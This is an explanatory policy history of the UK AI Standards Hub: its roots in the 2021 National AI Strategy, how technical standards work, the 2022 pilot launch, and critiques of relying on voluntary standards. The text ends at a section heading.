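# Origins of the UK AI Standards Hub in the 2021 National AI Strategy

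## Technical standards and British policy on them before September 2021

The UK AI Standards Hub (the Hub) helps British organisations find, use and help write technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in October 2022. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, led it, with the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) as partners. The Hub began as a short commitment in the National AI Strategy (the Strategy), which the government published on 22 September 2021. By then ministers had had a general policy on standards for two months. They also had institutions to carry it out, one of which dates from 1901.

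### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is a published document that sets out agreed good practice for a product, process or service. Some standards define terms, some give guidance, and some set requirements that an inspector can check. *Standards for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2021), an action plan that the UK government published two months before the Strategy, distinguished standards from regulation on the ground that standards are "of themselves voluntary".

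Firms follow technical standards for commercial reasons. A buyer and a supplier who use the same standard share the same expectations, and their equipment is more likely to work together. *Standardisation*, a UK government guidance page for businesses, adds that proof that a product meets an accepted standard can substitute for a famous brand, which matters most to small firms.

Committees of experts from companies, universities, government and elsewhere write standards, rather than the national standards bodies themselves, according to a set of slides on AI standards by BSI (2023). The committees decide by consensus, which BSI quotes as formally defined to mean general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It therefore takes a determined bloc of manufacturers or consumer groups, not a lone objector, to block a text.

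### How a country takes part: the example of ISO/IEC 42001

Two of the main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Countries take part through national bodies, and BSI represents the UK in both. According to ISO, a national body chooses for each technical committee whether to be a participating member, which can vote, or an observing member, which can comment but not vote.

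ISO and IEC run a joint subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021), dated five days after the Strategy, lists 33 participating members, including the UK, and 17 observers. BSI forms the British position through its committee ART/1, which BSI describes as the route for UK views into SC 42 and its European counterpart.

One of SC 42's projects at the time was ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard. Such a standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, rather than tests for AI products. An outside auditor can then check whether the organisation meets the requirements. The original proposal, which was open to British comment on BSI's page *ISO/IEC NP 5394 Information Technology*, gave the example of a process for finding and treating bias in training data. The standard was meant to suit organisations of any size that provide or use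 AI. The proposal also suggested that third-party certification could give governments a basis for regulation across many industries that would be more flexible than detailed rules for each sector.

A proposal of this kind passes through six stages, which ISO sets out as follows.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote for three months on whether the world needs the standard | A simple majority of participating members, at least five of which must nominate experts |
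| Preparatory | A working group writes successive drafts | Consensus among the experts, who act for themselves and not for their countries |
| Committee | Participating members comment and vote on a committee draft | Consensus on the technical content |
| Enquiry | All ISO members consult at home and vote within three months | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
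| Approval | All ISO members hold a final two-month vote, yes or no | The same thresholds as at enquiry |
| Publication | ISO's Central Secretariat publishes the text | No further vote |

SC 42 approved and registered the project on 26 August 2020, under a Canadian editor. The project had reached the committee stage when the government published the Strategy in September 2021, so the standard's content could still change. ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023, almost 40 months after approval (ISO/IEC, 2023).

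Britain was already well placed in this work and did not need a new initiative to take part in it. SC 42 had 24 active projects in September 2021, and British editors ran five of them, including a report on bias and a framework for describing machine-learning systems. However, the UK held none of the senior posts; the chair and the leaders of the working groups came from the United States, Canada, Ireland, Japan, China and South Korea.

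### How a voluntary standard can support a law

Product laws often state a broad aim, such as safety, and leave out the engineering details. A standard can supply them through what lawyers call presumption of conformity. The UK government's *Designated standards* explains that ministers "designate" a standard by publishing its reference on the government's website. A toy maker who follows a designated toy standard may then claim that the toy meets the matching legal requirements, and the authorities will presume it does unless evidence shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, and the maker is still responsible for obeying the law. UKAS, the UK's accreditation service, says that more than 4,000 standards can support British product regulation.

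This power was new in 2021. Before then, as BSI notes, the European Commission gave standards their legal effect by citing them in the EU's Official Journal. On 1 January 2021 the government designated all the relevant standards from the Commission's lists, and it has made its own decisions since. Officials compare a standard's provisions with the legal requirements and leave BSI to judge its technical quality. Anyone who thinks the standard does not meet those requirements then has 28 days to object.

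The government's list of product areas includes toys, lifts and medical devices but has no heading for AI, so no such legal role was available for ISO/IEC 42001 in Britain.

The EU was preparing to give AI standards a legal role. The Commission's draft Artificial Intelligence Act is dated 21 April 2021 (Burri and von Bothmer, 2021). That October, Commission officials explained to member states that AI systems meeting harmonised standards, the European equivalent of designated standards, would be presumed to conform with Articles 9 to 15, the draft's requirements for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). The final text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, kept this presumption.

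The UK had left the EU and had no vote on the Act. But BSI was still a member of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which are not EU institutions, and it took part in their new AI committee, JTC 21. The committee started work in 2021 with the Commission's support. British experts could therefore help write standards that might later carry weight in EU law, which gave standards diplomatic as well as commercial value for the UK.

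### The National Quality Infrastructure

A standard is of little use if nobody can measure what it requires or trust a certificate of compliance. The UK's National Quality Infrastructure is the system of standards, measurement, accreditation, conformity assessment (checking that a product or organisation meets a standard) and market surveillance (checking goods already on sale). In the action plan, the government named four institutions that deliver most of this system.

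BSI is the UK's national standards body. It is independent of government and operates under a Royal Charter, but a memorandum of understanding records the public interest in its work, and the government supports that work with grants. When BSI adopts an international standard as a British one, it withdraws any conflicting national standard so that British firms have one consistent set of standards.

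The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is the UK's national measurement institute and maintains the primary standards on which the accuracy of other British measurements depends. In 2021 it was wholly owned by the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). NPL was working on ways to monitor, quantify and trace the quality of data, a subject closer to AI than most of its traditional work.

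UKAS assesses whether laboratories, inspectors and certification companies are competent and impartial. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, then part of BEIS, was responsible for government policy on standards and accreditation. It was also the national regulator for consumer product safety and for legal metrology, the law on weights and measures.

With ISO/IEC 42001, for example, BSI's committee argues for British views while the text is in draft. After publication, a certification company audits an organisation against the standard, and UKAS can accredit the certification company. NPL has a smaller role because a management standard contains few quantities to measure. Measurement matters more for two other projects SC 42 was working on in 2021, on the robustness of neural networks and on how well a system classifies items.

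### British policy from January to July 2021

The UK AI Council's *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, was the first British policy paper that year to connect AI with standards. It made 16 recommendations for a national AI strategy, two of which mention standards. The council was an independent committee of experts that advised ministers. Its secretariat was the Office for AI, a joint unit of BEIS and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

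In recommendation 8, the Council urged the UK to lead in developing standards for data governance. But its fuller discussion of data governance covers model contracts for sharing data and a larger role for the Office for National Statistics, which are not matters for an ISO committee. In recommendation 10, the Council saw a chance for the UK to become a global leader in "good governance, standards and frameworks for AI". The supporting pages discuss the British presidency of the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments. Elsewhere the Council called in general terms for "adaptive and informed regulation and standards".

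In its roadmap, the Council asked for work on standards only in general terms. It did not propose a standards hub or mention BSI or NPL. The "hubs" it suggested were regional centres for AI research, with the Turing as their headquarters. The roadmap is good evidence that experts wanted Britain to influence AI standards, but it does little to explain where the Hub's design came from.

DCMS gave standards a much more definite role on 6 July 2021, when it launched the Plan for Digital Regulation. The UK government's *New plan to make Britain global leader in innovation-focused digital regulation*, the press release for the launch, told policymakers to regulate only when absolutely necessary and to consider measures such as technical standards first. The UK government's *Digital Regulation*, the plan itself, says officials should first ask whether any intervention is strictly necessary. If it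 is, they should consider non-regulatory tools, such as technical standards, before turning to regulation, which they should design to burden business as little as possible.

The plan also asked officials to consider how digital technical standards could support domestic rules "as a complement or alternative to regulation". A complementary standard helps firms to meet a legal duty, as designated standards do, whereas an alternative standard replaces the duty, so a firm that ignores it breaks no law. DCMS had recent experience of the first approach. It had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on a security standard for internet-connected consumer devices, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published, and it was preparing a Bill on the same subject.

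The plan did not choose between the two for AI. It contained no commitment on AI standards and listed an AI strategy among the documents due within three months. It also assumed that suitable standards would exist when officials looked for them.

On 22 July 2021 the UK government, jointly with BSI, NPL and UKAS, published the action plan *Standards for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. The plan conceded that reaching consensus can take a long time, so a standard may arrive too late to help a new technology. Anyone may take part in the process, but innovators and small firms find it hard to stay involved and be heard. An existing standard can also lock in an old technical solution and hold back a better one.

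To address these problems, BSI and its partners undertook to develop and review standards faster in priority areas, put standards into digital and machine-readable form, and involve more innovators, small firms and consumer representatives. The other three of the six actions concerned the state and called for closer coordination with the public research funder UK Research and Innovation, more awareness of standards among officials, and regular consideration of standards in policy-making. The Office for Product Safety and Standards was to set up a network of officials across departments to spread good practice.

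The government relied on BSI Flex for speed. Under this method, BSI publishes a standard early and revises it in quick rounds. BSI had used it for guidelines on safe working in the pandemic, issuing three versions between May and August 2020. ISO then took three months to publish an international standard based on the third. This was a success, but people focus more in an emergency, and experts disagree less about workplace hygiene than about fairness in an algorithm. AI standards have taken longer. ISO/IEC 42001 took 40 months. In Europe, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary measure" that lets urgent AI standards skip their final vote if the preceding enquiry goes well. Even so, a European standard on quality management for the AI Act took effect only on 14 October 2026, according to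 the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, five and a half years after the Commission's draft of the Act.

The promises on participation were less firm. BSI would hold more meetings online, the three bodies would run outreach campaigns, and officials would "explore the possibility" of funding to help innovators take part. By BSI's count, small and medium-sized firms supplied 14 percent of ART/1's 118 experts in 2023, compared with 18 percent from large companies and 24 percent from universities and research institutes. These figures do not show how many small firms could afford to stay involved for the years it takes to develop a standard.

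The action plan set policy for standards in general. Its introduction and its discussion of digital change refer to AI repeatedly, but its detailed commitments mention AI once, in a clause about preparing measurement services for it.

The plan also covered only standards within the remit of BSI, NPL and UKAS, directly or through the international bodies to which they belong, a limit that matters more for AI than for most technologies. The government expressly excluded "global digital technical standards that are developed by other fora and organisations". In a footnote, it acknowledged that several of these organisations have global reach and deep expertise, and that some may not fully follow the World Trade Organization's principles for international standards. It did not name any, but the Internet Engineering Task Force and the engineers' association IEEE are familiar examples of bodies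 outside ISO and IEC where experts write digital standards.

This left a gap between the two July papers. DCMS wanted officials to turn to digital technical standards before law, but the plan for improving the British standards system did not cover many of the places where experts write those standards. Under either plan, a British firm had no single place to ask which AI standards applied to it or where it could help shape new ones. The Hub would fit this gap well, but the connection is an inference. Neither paper proposed a standards hub for AI, and the government did not present the exclusion as a problem for a later body to solve.

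## The commitment in the National AI Strategy and the government's aims

The UK government promised a hub in its *National AI Strategy* (2021), two months after the July papers. The Strategy is a ten-year plan with three pillars: investment in research and skills, the spread of AI to every sector and region, and governance. The Office for AI published it and took responsibility for delivering it. The Hub belongs to the governance pillar, in which the government said it wanted Britain's rules for AI to be the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation".

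### Three mentions, two wordings

The strategy mentions the Hub in three places. In the summary table at the front, the government committed to "Pilot an AI Standards Hub to coordinate UK engagement in AI standardisation globally", and Action 3 of the governance pillar repeats this clause word for word. In the pillar's passage on standards, however, the government said only that it was "exploring with stakeholders" a pilot, whose purpose was "to expand the UK's international engagement and thought leadership".

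Read alone, that passage suggests the Hub was still an idea under discussion. In the action list, the Hub is a definite commitment, and "explore" applies only to a separate toolkit. The mismatch may just be untidy drafting. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2022) action plan, which reported on progress in July 2022, used the firmer wording.

The two stated purposes also differ, since coordinating means bringing existing participants together to argue for consistent positions, while expanding engagement means recruiting new ones. BSI's committee ART/1 already formed the British position at ISO and IEC, so a hub that coordinated in any strong sense would have had to duplicate BSI's work or depend on it. Recruitment was a clearer job, and it seems to have prevailed. Oxford Information Labs' *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (2023), a review for the department that had by then taken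 over DCMS's role, gives the Hub four aims that do not include coordination: the British AI community should be well informed about standards, it should be able to influence them, the UK's voice should have international recognition, and standards should support governance and innovation.

The deadline for the Hub differs between versions of the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). Version 1.2, which the Culture Secretary presented to Parliament, lists the Hub under "next 6 months", or by late March 2022. The web version, dated 22 September 2021, lists it under "next 6-12 months". The government announced the pilot in January 2022, within both limits, but the Hub opened on 12 October 2022, nearly three weeks after the later deadline. The July 2022 action plan, published before the Hub opened, counts the announcement as progress on the commitment.

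The government gave no budget for the Hub in the Strategy's summary table, governance pillar or closing section on next steps, though it gave sums for other work, such as £250 million for the NHS AI Lab and £1 million for research on data trusts. It also named no partner for the Hub. BSI and NPL appear near the Hub in the text, but as members of a separate coordination initiative, and the Turing appears in the pillar for its work with regulators and on ethics guidance for the public sector. Later histories can give the impression that the Strategy did name a partner. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) mentions the Turing's part in the Hub while summarising the Strategy, although the government did not announce that part until January 2022.

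The government set no measure of success for the Hub either. It promised to publish quantitative indicators for the Strategy as a whole, separately and at regular intervals, but in the action plan ten months later it was still "committed to developing appropriate metrics". The Hub was meant to expand British participation in AI standards work. Without a count of how many British experts took part in 2021, nobody could later say by how much the Hub had raised the number.

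### Why the Office for AI wanted standards

The Office for AI argued that British researchers could take their methods for making AI systems accurate, secure and reliable into international committees, which could turn them into specifications that anyone can follow. Regulators and firms in the UK could then use these specifications, reducing the need for detailed law. Building on the Plan for Digital Regulation, the Office for AI described standards as an "agile and pro-innovation way to regulate AI technologies" that would complement traditional regulation. Because the specifications are international, a firm could also use the same ones in several markets, which would cut its compliance costs and make it easier to export.

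Common standards could also make British regulation of AI more consistent. The UK left AI to existing regulators, each responsible for its own sector or subject, and the Office for AI admitted that they might impose contradictory requirements. It also warned that the growing work of international forums and standards bodies "could overtake a national effort to build a consistent approach", which gave the UK a reason to help write standards that other countries might otherwise write without it.

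The UK government set out five benefits that it wanted from global AI standards:

- **Research and innovation.** Clear definitions and processes should lower costs for innovators and make products more consistent.
- **Trade.** Shared standards should reduce technical barriers between markets.
- **Business opportunities.** Firms that help write standards gain market knowledge, customers and research partners.
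- **Safety, security and trust.** Standards for matters such as accuracy, explainability and reliability should build these qualities into products.
- **Conformity assessment and compliance.** Standards should support testing and certification before a product goes on sale, and give firms a way to meet legal requirements.

These are hopes, as the repeated "should" indicates, and the government put no figure on any of them. Most also do not depend on who writes the standard. A British exporter gains from a common specification even if no British expert helped to draft it; only the business contacts come from taking part. The case for a hub therefore rests largely on the belief that British participation would make standards better or bring them closer to British interests. *The UK's National AI Strategy*, a page on the AI Standards Hub's website, warns that without more British engagement,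 others may develop standards that "conflict with UK values".

The Office for AI cited four active AI projects under British leadership at ISO and IEC as evidence of British influence. It said that BSI was leading on five subjects: concepts and terminology, data, bias, governance implications and data life cycles. British editors were running five projects. At ETSI, the UK had started a specification group on securing AI, and the National Cyber Security Centre led the group's report on the security of data supply chains. The Office for AI also described ISO/IEC 42001, although that standard's editor was Canadian.

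These examples show that a small number of British specialists already had influence, but not why the country needed a hub. A better reason, given on the Hub's own page, is that the standards landscape is hard to navigate, especially for small firms and civil society organisations. The government came closest to giving this reason in the Strategy when it spoke of encouraging "a wide set of stakeholders" to join standards bodies.

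### Weak points in the argument

Experts must agree on what they are specifying before research can become a specification. Explainability was one of the Office for AI's examples, but *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) found no consensus on the term's meaning among people who work on AI standards. A hub can bring these people together, but it cannot settle the definition while researchers still disagree about it.

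The government committed itself to the Hub before it knew how much British regulation would rely on standards. The Office for AI called standards "crucial" to the British model of AI governance, but ministers had not yet chosen that model. In the same pillar of the strategy, the Office listed three main options: remove some existing rules, keep the sector-based approach, or add principles or rules for AI that apply across sectors. It left the choice to a White Paper, a formal statement of government policy, which was due in early 2022 but came out in 2023.

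The savings on compliance depend on foreign regulators. Under the EU's AI Act, the standards with legal weight come from CEN and CENELEC. As Nannini and colleagues point out, these bodies can adopt an ISO/IEC standard or write their own. If they write their own, a British exporter that follows the international standard still has to check its work against the European one. That possibility is a good reason to send British experts to the European committees as well, but it makes the promised savings less certain than the Strategy implies.

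### Three neighbouring commitments

The governance pillar contains three other promises that readers have confused with the Hub or could easily confuse with it.

| Commitment | Lead body in the Strategy | Due (version 1.2) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Standards Hub | None named | Within 6 months | Announcement in January 2022, opening in October 2022 |
| Standards engagement toolkit | None named | 12 months and beyond | Became part of the Hub |
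| AI assurance roadmap | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Within 3 months | Publication in 2021 |
| Algorithmic transparency standard | Central Digital and Data Office | Analysis within 6 months | Publication in November 2021 |

The toolkit was meant to guide British organisations from different fields into international standards work. The government promised only to explore it, and the July 2022 action plan does not mention it. According to the AI Standards Hub page, the toolkit "is being delivered through the AI Standards Hub". The page describes educational materials and practical tools for businesses, and links to the training section of the Hub's website. The Hub and the toolkit were easy to confuse from the start. The law firm CMS's note on the announcement, *‘AI Hub’ introduced*, put the Hub under the second pillar and gave the toolkit a deadline of 6 to 12 months, although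 the Strategy listed it among the long-term actions.

The assurance roadmap set out who should do what to develop a UK market for checking AI systems. AI assurance covers audits, impact assessments, certification and other ways of finding out whether a system is trustworthy and telling others. The Office for AI thought that the UK, with its strong legal and professional services, could build a significant assurance industry, but found the existing one fragmented. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's advisory body on the ethics of data and AI, therefore produced the roadmap. Standards, which were the Hub's concern, matter to this plan because they give auditors agreed criteria for judging a system. Without them, buyer and seller may disagree about what result is acceptable.

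The algorithmic transparency standard is a different kind of standard, because the government could apply it to its own departments without an international committee agreeing the text. The Central Digital and Data Office, part of the Cabinet Office, developed it for use across government, so that public bodies would be open about the algorithms they use. There was already concern about unfair decisions, and the Commission on Race and Ethnic Disparities had recommended a mandatory duty of transparency for public bodies whose algorithms affect significant decisions about individuals.

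Nannini and colleagues appear to conflate the algorithmic transparency standard with the AI Standards Hub. They describe a "cross-government standard hub for algorithmic transparency", which they say the government announced in November 2021. The government published the transparency standard that month, but it announced the Hub, which concerns AI standards in general, in January 2022. The government's July 2022 action plan lists the transparency standard, the assurance roadmap and the Hub as three separate items.

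### Voluntary standards and questions of rights

Critics objected early that standards alone could not do enough. On the day the Strategy came out, Anna Thomas, director of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), called a standards hub "a first important step". But in *IFOW responds to UK Government AI Strategy* (2021), she urged ministers to move quickly to an "overarching, principles-led regime to promote accountability in the public interest".

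Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, went further in a debate in May 2022. He wanted standards for impact and risk assessment, audit and monitoring "to be enshrined in regulation" (Parallel Parliament, 2022). He also hoped that the Turing would use the Hub to pursue the question of which rules should apply to high-risk uses. This went beyond the government's commitment, as the Strategy gave the Hub no role in making regulation. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022), the minister, Lord Parkinson, replied that governance should suit the context and be proportionate to the actual impact on people. He pointed to the coming White Paper and did not mention the Hub.

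The more fundamental objection is about who should decide. Engineers can agree on how to measure a system's error rate, but they have no special authority to say how many people it may wrongly refuse a benefit, or whether it matters that most of them belong to one ethnic group. Yet writing a standard on accuracy or bias may require answering such questions, at least implicitly. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies "seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy" to make such decisions about fundamental rights. The Office for AI itself described standards development as "industry-led".

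Galvagna wrote about the EU, where the AI Act gives standards a formal role in showing compliance. British standards bodies had less power over AI, so their lack of legitimacy did less harm. But the EU's standards are at least subordinate to a statute that sets requirements for high-risk AI, and the UK had no equivalent statute.

Committees may also avoid hard questions. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), a study of the AI Act's accuracy requirement, reports that European standards processes typically avoid questions about values. Avoiding these questions eases the worry that engineers on committees will make political choices, but it leaves those choices to developers. Wider participation, which the Hub was set up to encourage, would help with missing expertise but would not give a committee a public mandate.

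After the White Paper, one peer repeated the complaint in a Lords debate of July 2023, describing the paper as "suggesting an almost entirely voluntary approach to regulation" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The government replied in the same debate that standards and assurance techniques would make "safety, trust and security" central to AI products, and gave the Hub as an example. The Office for AI had described the fourth benefit in almost exactly the same way in 2021. The reply restates the aim and does not address who should settle disputes about values.

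The Strategy contains a better reply to the charge that people had only voluntary standards to protect them. The Office for AI argued that laws on data protection, equality and human rights already applied to AI, and that standards were there to supplement them. It also argued that any single AI law would have to leave the detail to the level of particular harms and uses. This answers the charge, but it is less convincing as a defence of the whole system, because the Office for AI also conceded that some problems might "fall between the gaps" in regulators' responsibilities. Voluntary standards are least reliable in those gaps, because no regulator can insist on them there.

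### Judgements from 2025 and 2026

Recent writers have criticised the UK more for having too little law behind its standards than for using them. Ritchie and colleagues treat the Hub as a minor part of a light-touch approach in which existing regulators governed the uses of AI and nobody regulated the development of the most advanced models. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 strengthened doubts that this was enough. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for the development of these models, which technical standards could support but not replace.

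In January 2025, the government accepted part of this criticism. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), it agreed that AI-specific legislation was necessary and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. It had not yet closed the gap when Ritchie and colleagues wrote that July.

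In August 2026, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compared policy in seven countries and the EU in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They found that the UK still relied on existing regulators and non-statutory principles. In their view, this can fit rules to the harms of each sector, but only if the regulators have enough authority and money. They also observe that voluntary guidance may explain a practice in more detail than a law does, "yet create no penalty when an organization ignores it". The algorithmic transparency standard, however, became mandatory for central government in 2024, though not for private developers. Prabhakar and colleagues assess policies as written, not their results, so their work cannot show whether voluntary standards have changed how British firms behave.

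The same dispute has reached foreign policy. In a Lords exchange in June 2026, which Westminster Brief published as *Artificial Intelligence*, Lord Clement-Jones asked whether Britain should now champion binding international obligations instead of "voluntary commitments that have clearly failed". The minister hoped for global standards "based on the approach we are taking here in the UK". Both meant international rules for AI in general, not the technical standards that ISO and IEC publish.

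## From the January 2022 announcement to a working pilot

On 12 January 2022 Chris Philp, the DCMS minister for technology and the digital economy, confirmed that the Turing would lead a trial of the Hub, with support from BSI and NPL. The Strategy had not assigned anyone to run it. The UK government's press release, *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, included his statement alongside others from a BEIS minister and senior figures at all three partners.

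### Four tasks and several gaps

The government gave the pilot four tasks:

- bring together information about standards, and about projects to write them, in a form that is easy to use
- hold workshops and events and build an online platform, so that the AI community would engage with standards work in a more coordinated way
- create tools and guidance for training, so that businesses and others could help write standards
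- explore collaboration with similar initiatives abroad.

BSI's committee ART/1 continued to form the British position at ISO and IEC. The Hub did not draft standards or vote on them, and could affect them only through the people it informed, trained or introduced to the committees.

The government gave no budget, opening date or length for the pilot, and no target for how many people the Hub should reach. It promised details of how to join "in due course". DLA Piper's *UK government announces initiative to shape global AI standards* (2022), a law firm's note, called the specifics "fluid". The Turing was to hold roundtables first to shape the Hub's activities. Ministers had already settled the partners and the tasks, so the roundtables could adjust the plan but were unlikely to replace it.

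### The adoption figures

The government announced the Hub alongside new research on AI in business. The government said that about 432,000 British businesses already used AI and that more than 1.3 million would by 2040. The figures come from *AI activity in UK businesses* (Evans and Heimann, 2022), for which the consultancy Capital Economics modelled AI adoption and spending for DCMS.

The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,019 private firms for the study. Evans and Heimann excluded 11 replies from very small firms that claimed to have spent more than £10 million on AI, which left 2,008. They counted a firm as a user if it had at least one of five technologies: machine learning, language processing, computer vision, AI hardware, or AI for managing and analysing data. They then scaled the answers up to the country's 2.8 million registered private businesses and estimated that 15 percent, or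 432,000, used AI. Other methods give very different results. A European Commission survey, whose sample was not presented as representative of the whole economy, had put the British rate at 34 percent. The ONS, the national statistics office, still calls the measurement of AI use "an evolving area".

The forecast rests on more assumptions. In their central scenario, Evans and Heimann assumed that every firm piloting or planning to use AI in 2020 would be using it by 2030, which gives 912,000 firms. They reached 1.3 million by assuming that a tenth of the remaining firms would follow in the 2030s, although these firms had told YouGov they had no such plans. Less favourable assumptions give 1.1 million, and more favourable ones give 1.6 million. They also excluded any technology that did not exist in 2020, which looked dated within a year, after ChatGPT was released.

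The government's figures for firms and spending come from different scenarios, which a reader of the press release would not guess. The 1.3 million firms belong to the central scenario, in which annual spending on AI and related labour rises from about £63 billion in 2020 to £388 billion in 2040. The press release puts spending in 2040 at "more than £200 billion", which is close to the £236 billion in the lowest scenario, so the claim is cautious and true in all three.

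Neither figure shows that the country needed a Hub. YouGov asked firms which AI technologies they used, how they had acquired them, what they had spent and how much more they expected to spend, but it did not ask about standards. The 432,000 therefore includes firms using AI whether or not they had ever looked for a standard or had trouble finding one.

Evans and Heimann reviewed other surveys of what holds firms back, and standards might ease some of the obstacles those surveys found. For example, about 30 percent of British firms in the European survey worried about liability for damage caused by AI. But the external obstacle that firms cited most was a shortage of skilled people, and Evans and Heimann declined to make policy recommendations. In its July 2022 action plan, the UK government listed the research under the Strategy's second pillar, on the spread of AI, and the Hub under the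 third, on governance. At most, the figures show that many firms had a possible use for AI standards and that their number was likely to grow.

### From roundtables to opening day

The roundtables gave better evidence of need. According to the AI Standards Hub, the Turing, BSI and NPL held six: one each for established AI developers, large companies that buy AI, start-ups, regulators, civil society and consumer groups, and experts who already worked with standards bodies. Academic researchers had no session of their own, although the Hub's staff counted them among the groups underrepresented in standards work.

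techUK, the trade association for technology companies, invited its members to the developers' session, an online discussion with one place per company. The Turing wanted to hear how much AI standards mattered in each firm's field, which subjects the Hub should cover, what made it hard to use standards or help write them, and how the Hub could help. These are good questions for designing a service. The invitation did not ask whether a new body was the right answer, or whether BSI could have done the same work with more money.

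The partners also surveyed more than 300 people. Most of those they consulted had very little experience of standards work, and every group rated the importance of standards higher than the thought it had given them so far. This gap between interest and experience is the strongest early argument for the Hub. But the partners described the respondents as "interested individuals", so the results do not show how common the gap was among British organisations. The government had also decided on the Hub before this evidence was available.

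According to Parallel Parliament, an MP had meanwhile asked, in a question dated 22 February 2022, what discussions DCMS officials had held with industry leaders and academics "when designing" the Hub. Philp replied on 1 March without naming any. He restated the pilot's purpose, listed related policies, and said that the pilot "will involve" industry and academics, including through the Turing's roundtables. Officials may still have consulted people during the design, since the Office for AI had written in the Strategy that it was exploring the idea with stakeholders, but Philp did not say who those stakeholders were.

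The database changed less than any other part of the plan. In February 2022 the law firm CMS understood that the team was building an "AI Standards Observatory", a repository that would point users to the standards relevant to them. The team planned to develop a searchable matrix of AI themes with help from BSI and others, and to take account of the EU's draft AI Act. The database held nearly 300 standards when the Hub opened and 346 at the end of the pilot. Users could filter the list and see what stage each draft had reached, which matters to anyone who wants to comment before a text is final.

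The team presented its plans at the Turing's AI UK conference on 22 and 23 March 2022. AIhub's *AI UK* (2022), a report on the conference, lists four activities: the observatory, community building, training, and research on matters such as gaps in existing standards. Research had replaced international collaboration, which was the fourth task in January. The Hub's staff continued to promise international engagement, but they used the March list for the four "pillars" of work at the opening.

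In its action plan of 18 July, the government added little about the hub and gave no opening date. It said work would continue on AI standards "for a UK context", an odd phrase given its January promise to shape global standards.

The Hub opened on 12 October 2022 with a day of talks at Kings Place in London and online. The AI Standards Hub (2022) lists a ministerial speech, a session on strategy, and another that began the Hub's work on trustworthy AI, its first theme. 108 people attended in person and 916 online. The prime minister whose government had announced the Hub had left office five weeks earlier. Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub* mistakenly reports that the government had trialled the Hub in January 2022. The January press release may have contributed to the error, because it quotes NPL's chief executive saying "we are now launching"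 the pilot, although the government says elsewhere in the release that the launch was still to come.

### The timetable and the money

The announcement came 112 days after the Strategy, within the six-month target. The hub opened 273 days after the announcement, nearly 13 months after the Strategy. Whether the government met its target depends on what it had promised. It had committed to "pilot" a hub, which on a plain reading requires a hub that people can use. The six-month deadline fell on 22 March 2022, the first day of the AI UK conference, where the team said that there had not yet been any public-facing activity.

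The end date also moved. Philp told Parliament that he expected the pilot to complete its initial activities by the end of 2022. The UK government's *AI Standards Hub pilot evaluation report* dates the pilot from October 2022 to March 2023, so it was less than half over by the end of 2022. Philp may have meant only the roundtables and the opening by "initial activities". If he meant the whole six-month pilot, the Hub would have had to open by early July. A delay of about three months is modest for three organisations setting up a joint service, and there is no sign that it did harm.

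The cost became public only after the pilot, when Oxford Information Labs, which evaluated it, put the seed funding at about £1.3 million. The money came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over DCMS's role in the Hub in 2023, and the three partners added staff time and other contributions in kind. This was a small sum for AI policy. A research programme on AI ethics and regulation in the government's July 2022 action plan had £8.5 million. It is unclear how much of the £1.3 million the partners spent. DSIT asked them to address the risk of underspending in future, and two had at times reported budget estimates because they could not produce actual figures by the deadline.

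The Hub also had no follow-on funding. DSIT wanted the partners to find other sources of income and take full ownership of the Hub, while the partners hoped DSIT would keep contributing. The partners told the evaluators that a six-month horizon and uncertain funding had made it harder to set long-term goals.

### How the aims changed

Over the same period, the government and its partners restated what the Hub was for.

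| Subject | Strategy, September 2021 | Announcement, January 2022 | Evaluation, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | No mention for the Hub | Bring together information about standards | The UK AI community is well informed about AI standards |
| Taking part | Coordinate and expand UK engagement | Increase engagement through events, a platform and training | The community can influence and engage in standards work effectively |
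| International standing | Expand UK thought leadership | Explore collaboration with similar initiatives | The UK's voice in AI standards has international recognition |
| Governance and innovation | A benefit of standards in general | Improve AI governance and complement regulation | Standards support AI governance and innovation |

Coordination was the Hub's main purpose in the Strategy, but it gradually became less prominent. In January 2022 it was something that workshops and a website might encourage, and the 2023 goals omit it. Meanwhile, information went from not being mentioned to coming first. When the Hub opened, AIhub's *Launch of the AI Standards Hub* (2022) gave its aim as helping people to "understand, use, and develop standards". Helping firms use existing standards is worthwhile, but it does not by itself increase British influence over new ones.

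The aims also became harder to test. In January 2022 the government described activities the Hub would carry out, such as holding events and publishing guidance, and anyone could check whether it had done them. The 2023 goals describe outcomes, such as international recognition for the UK's voice, which can't be tested without deciding whose recognition counts and how to observe it.

### What the 2023 evaluation could measure

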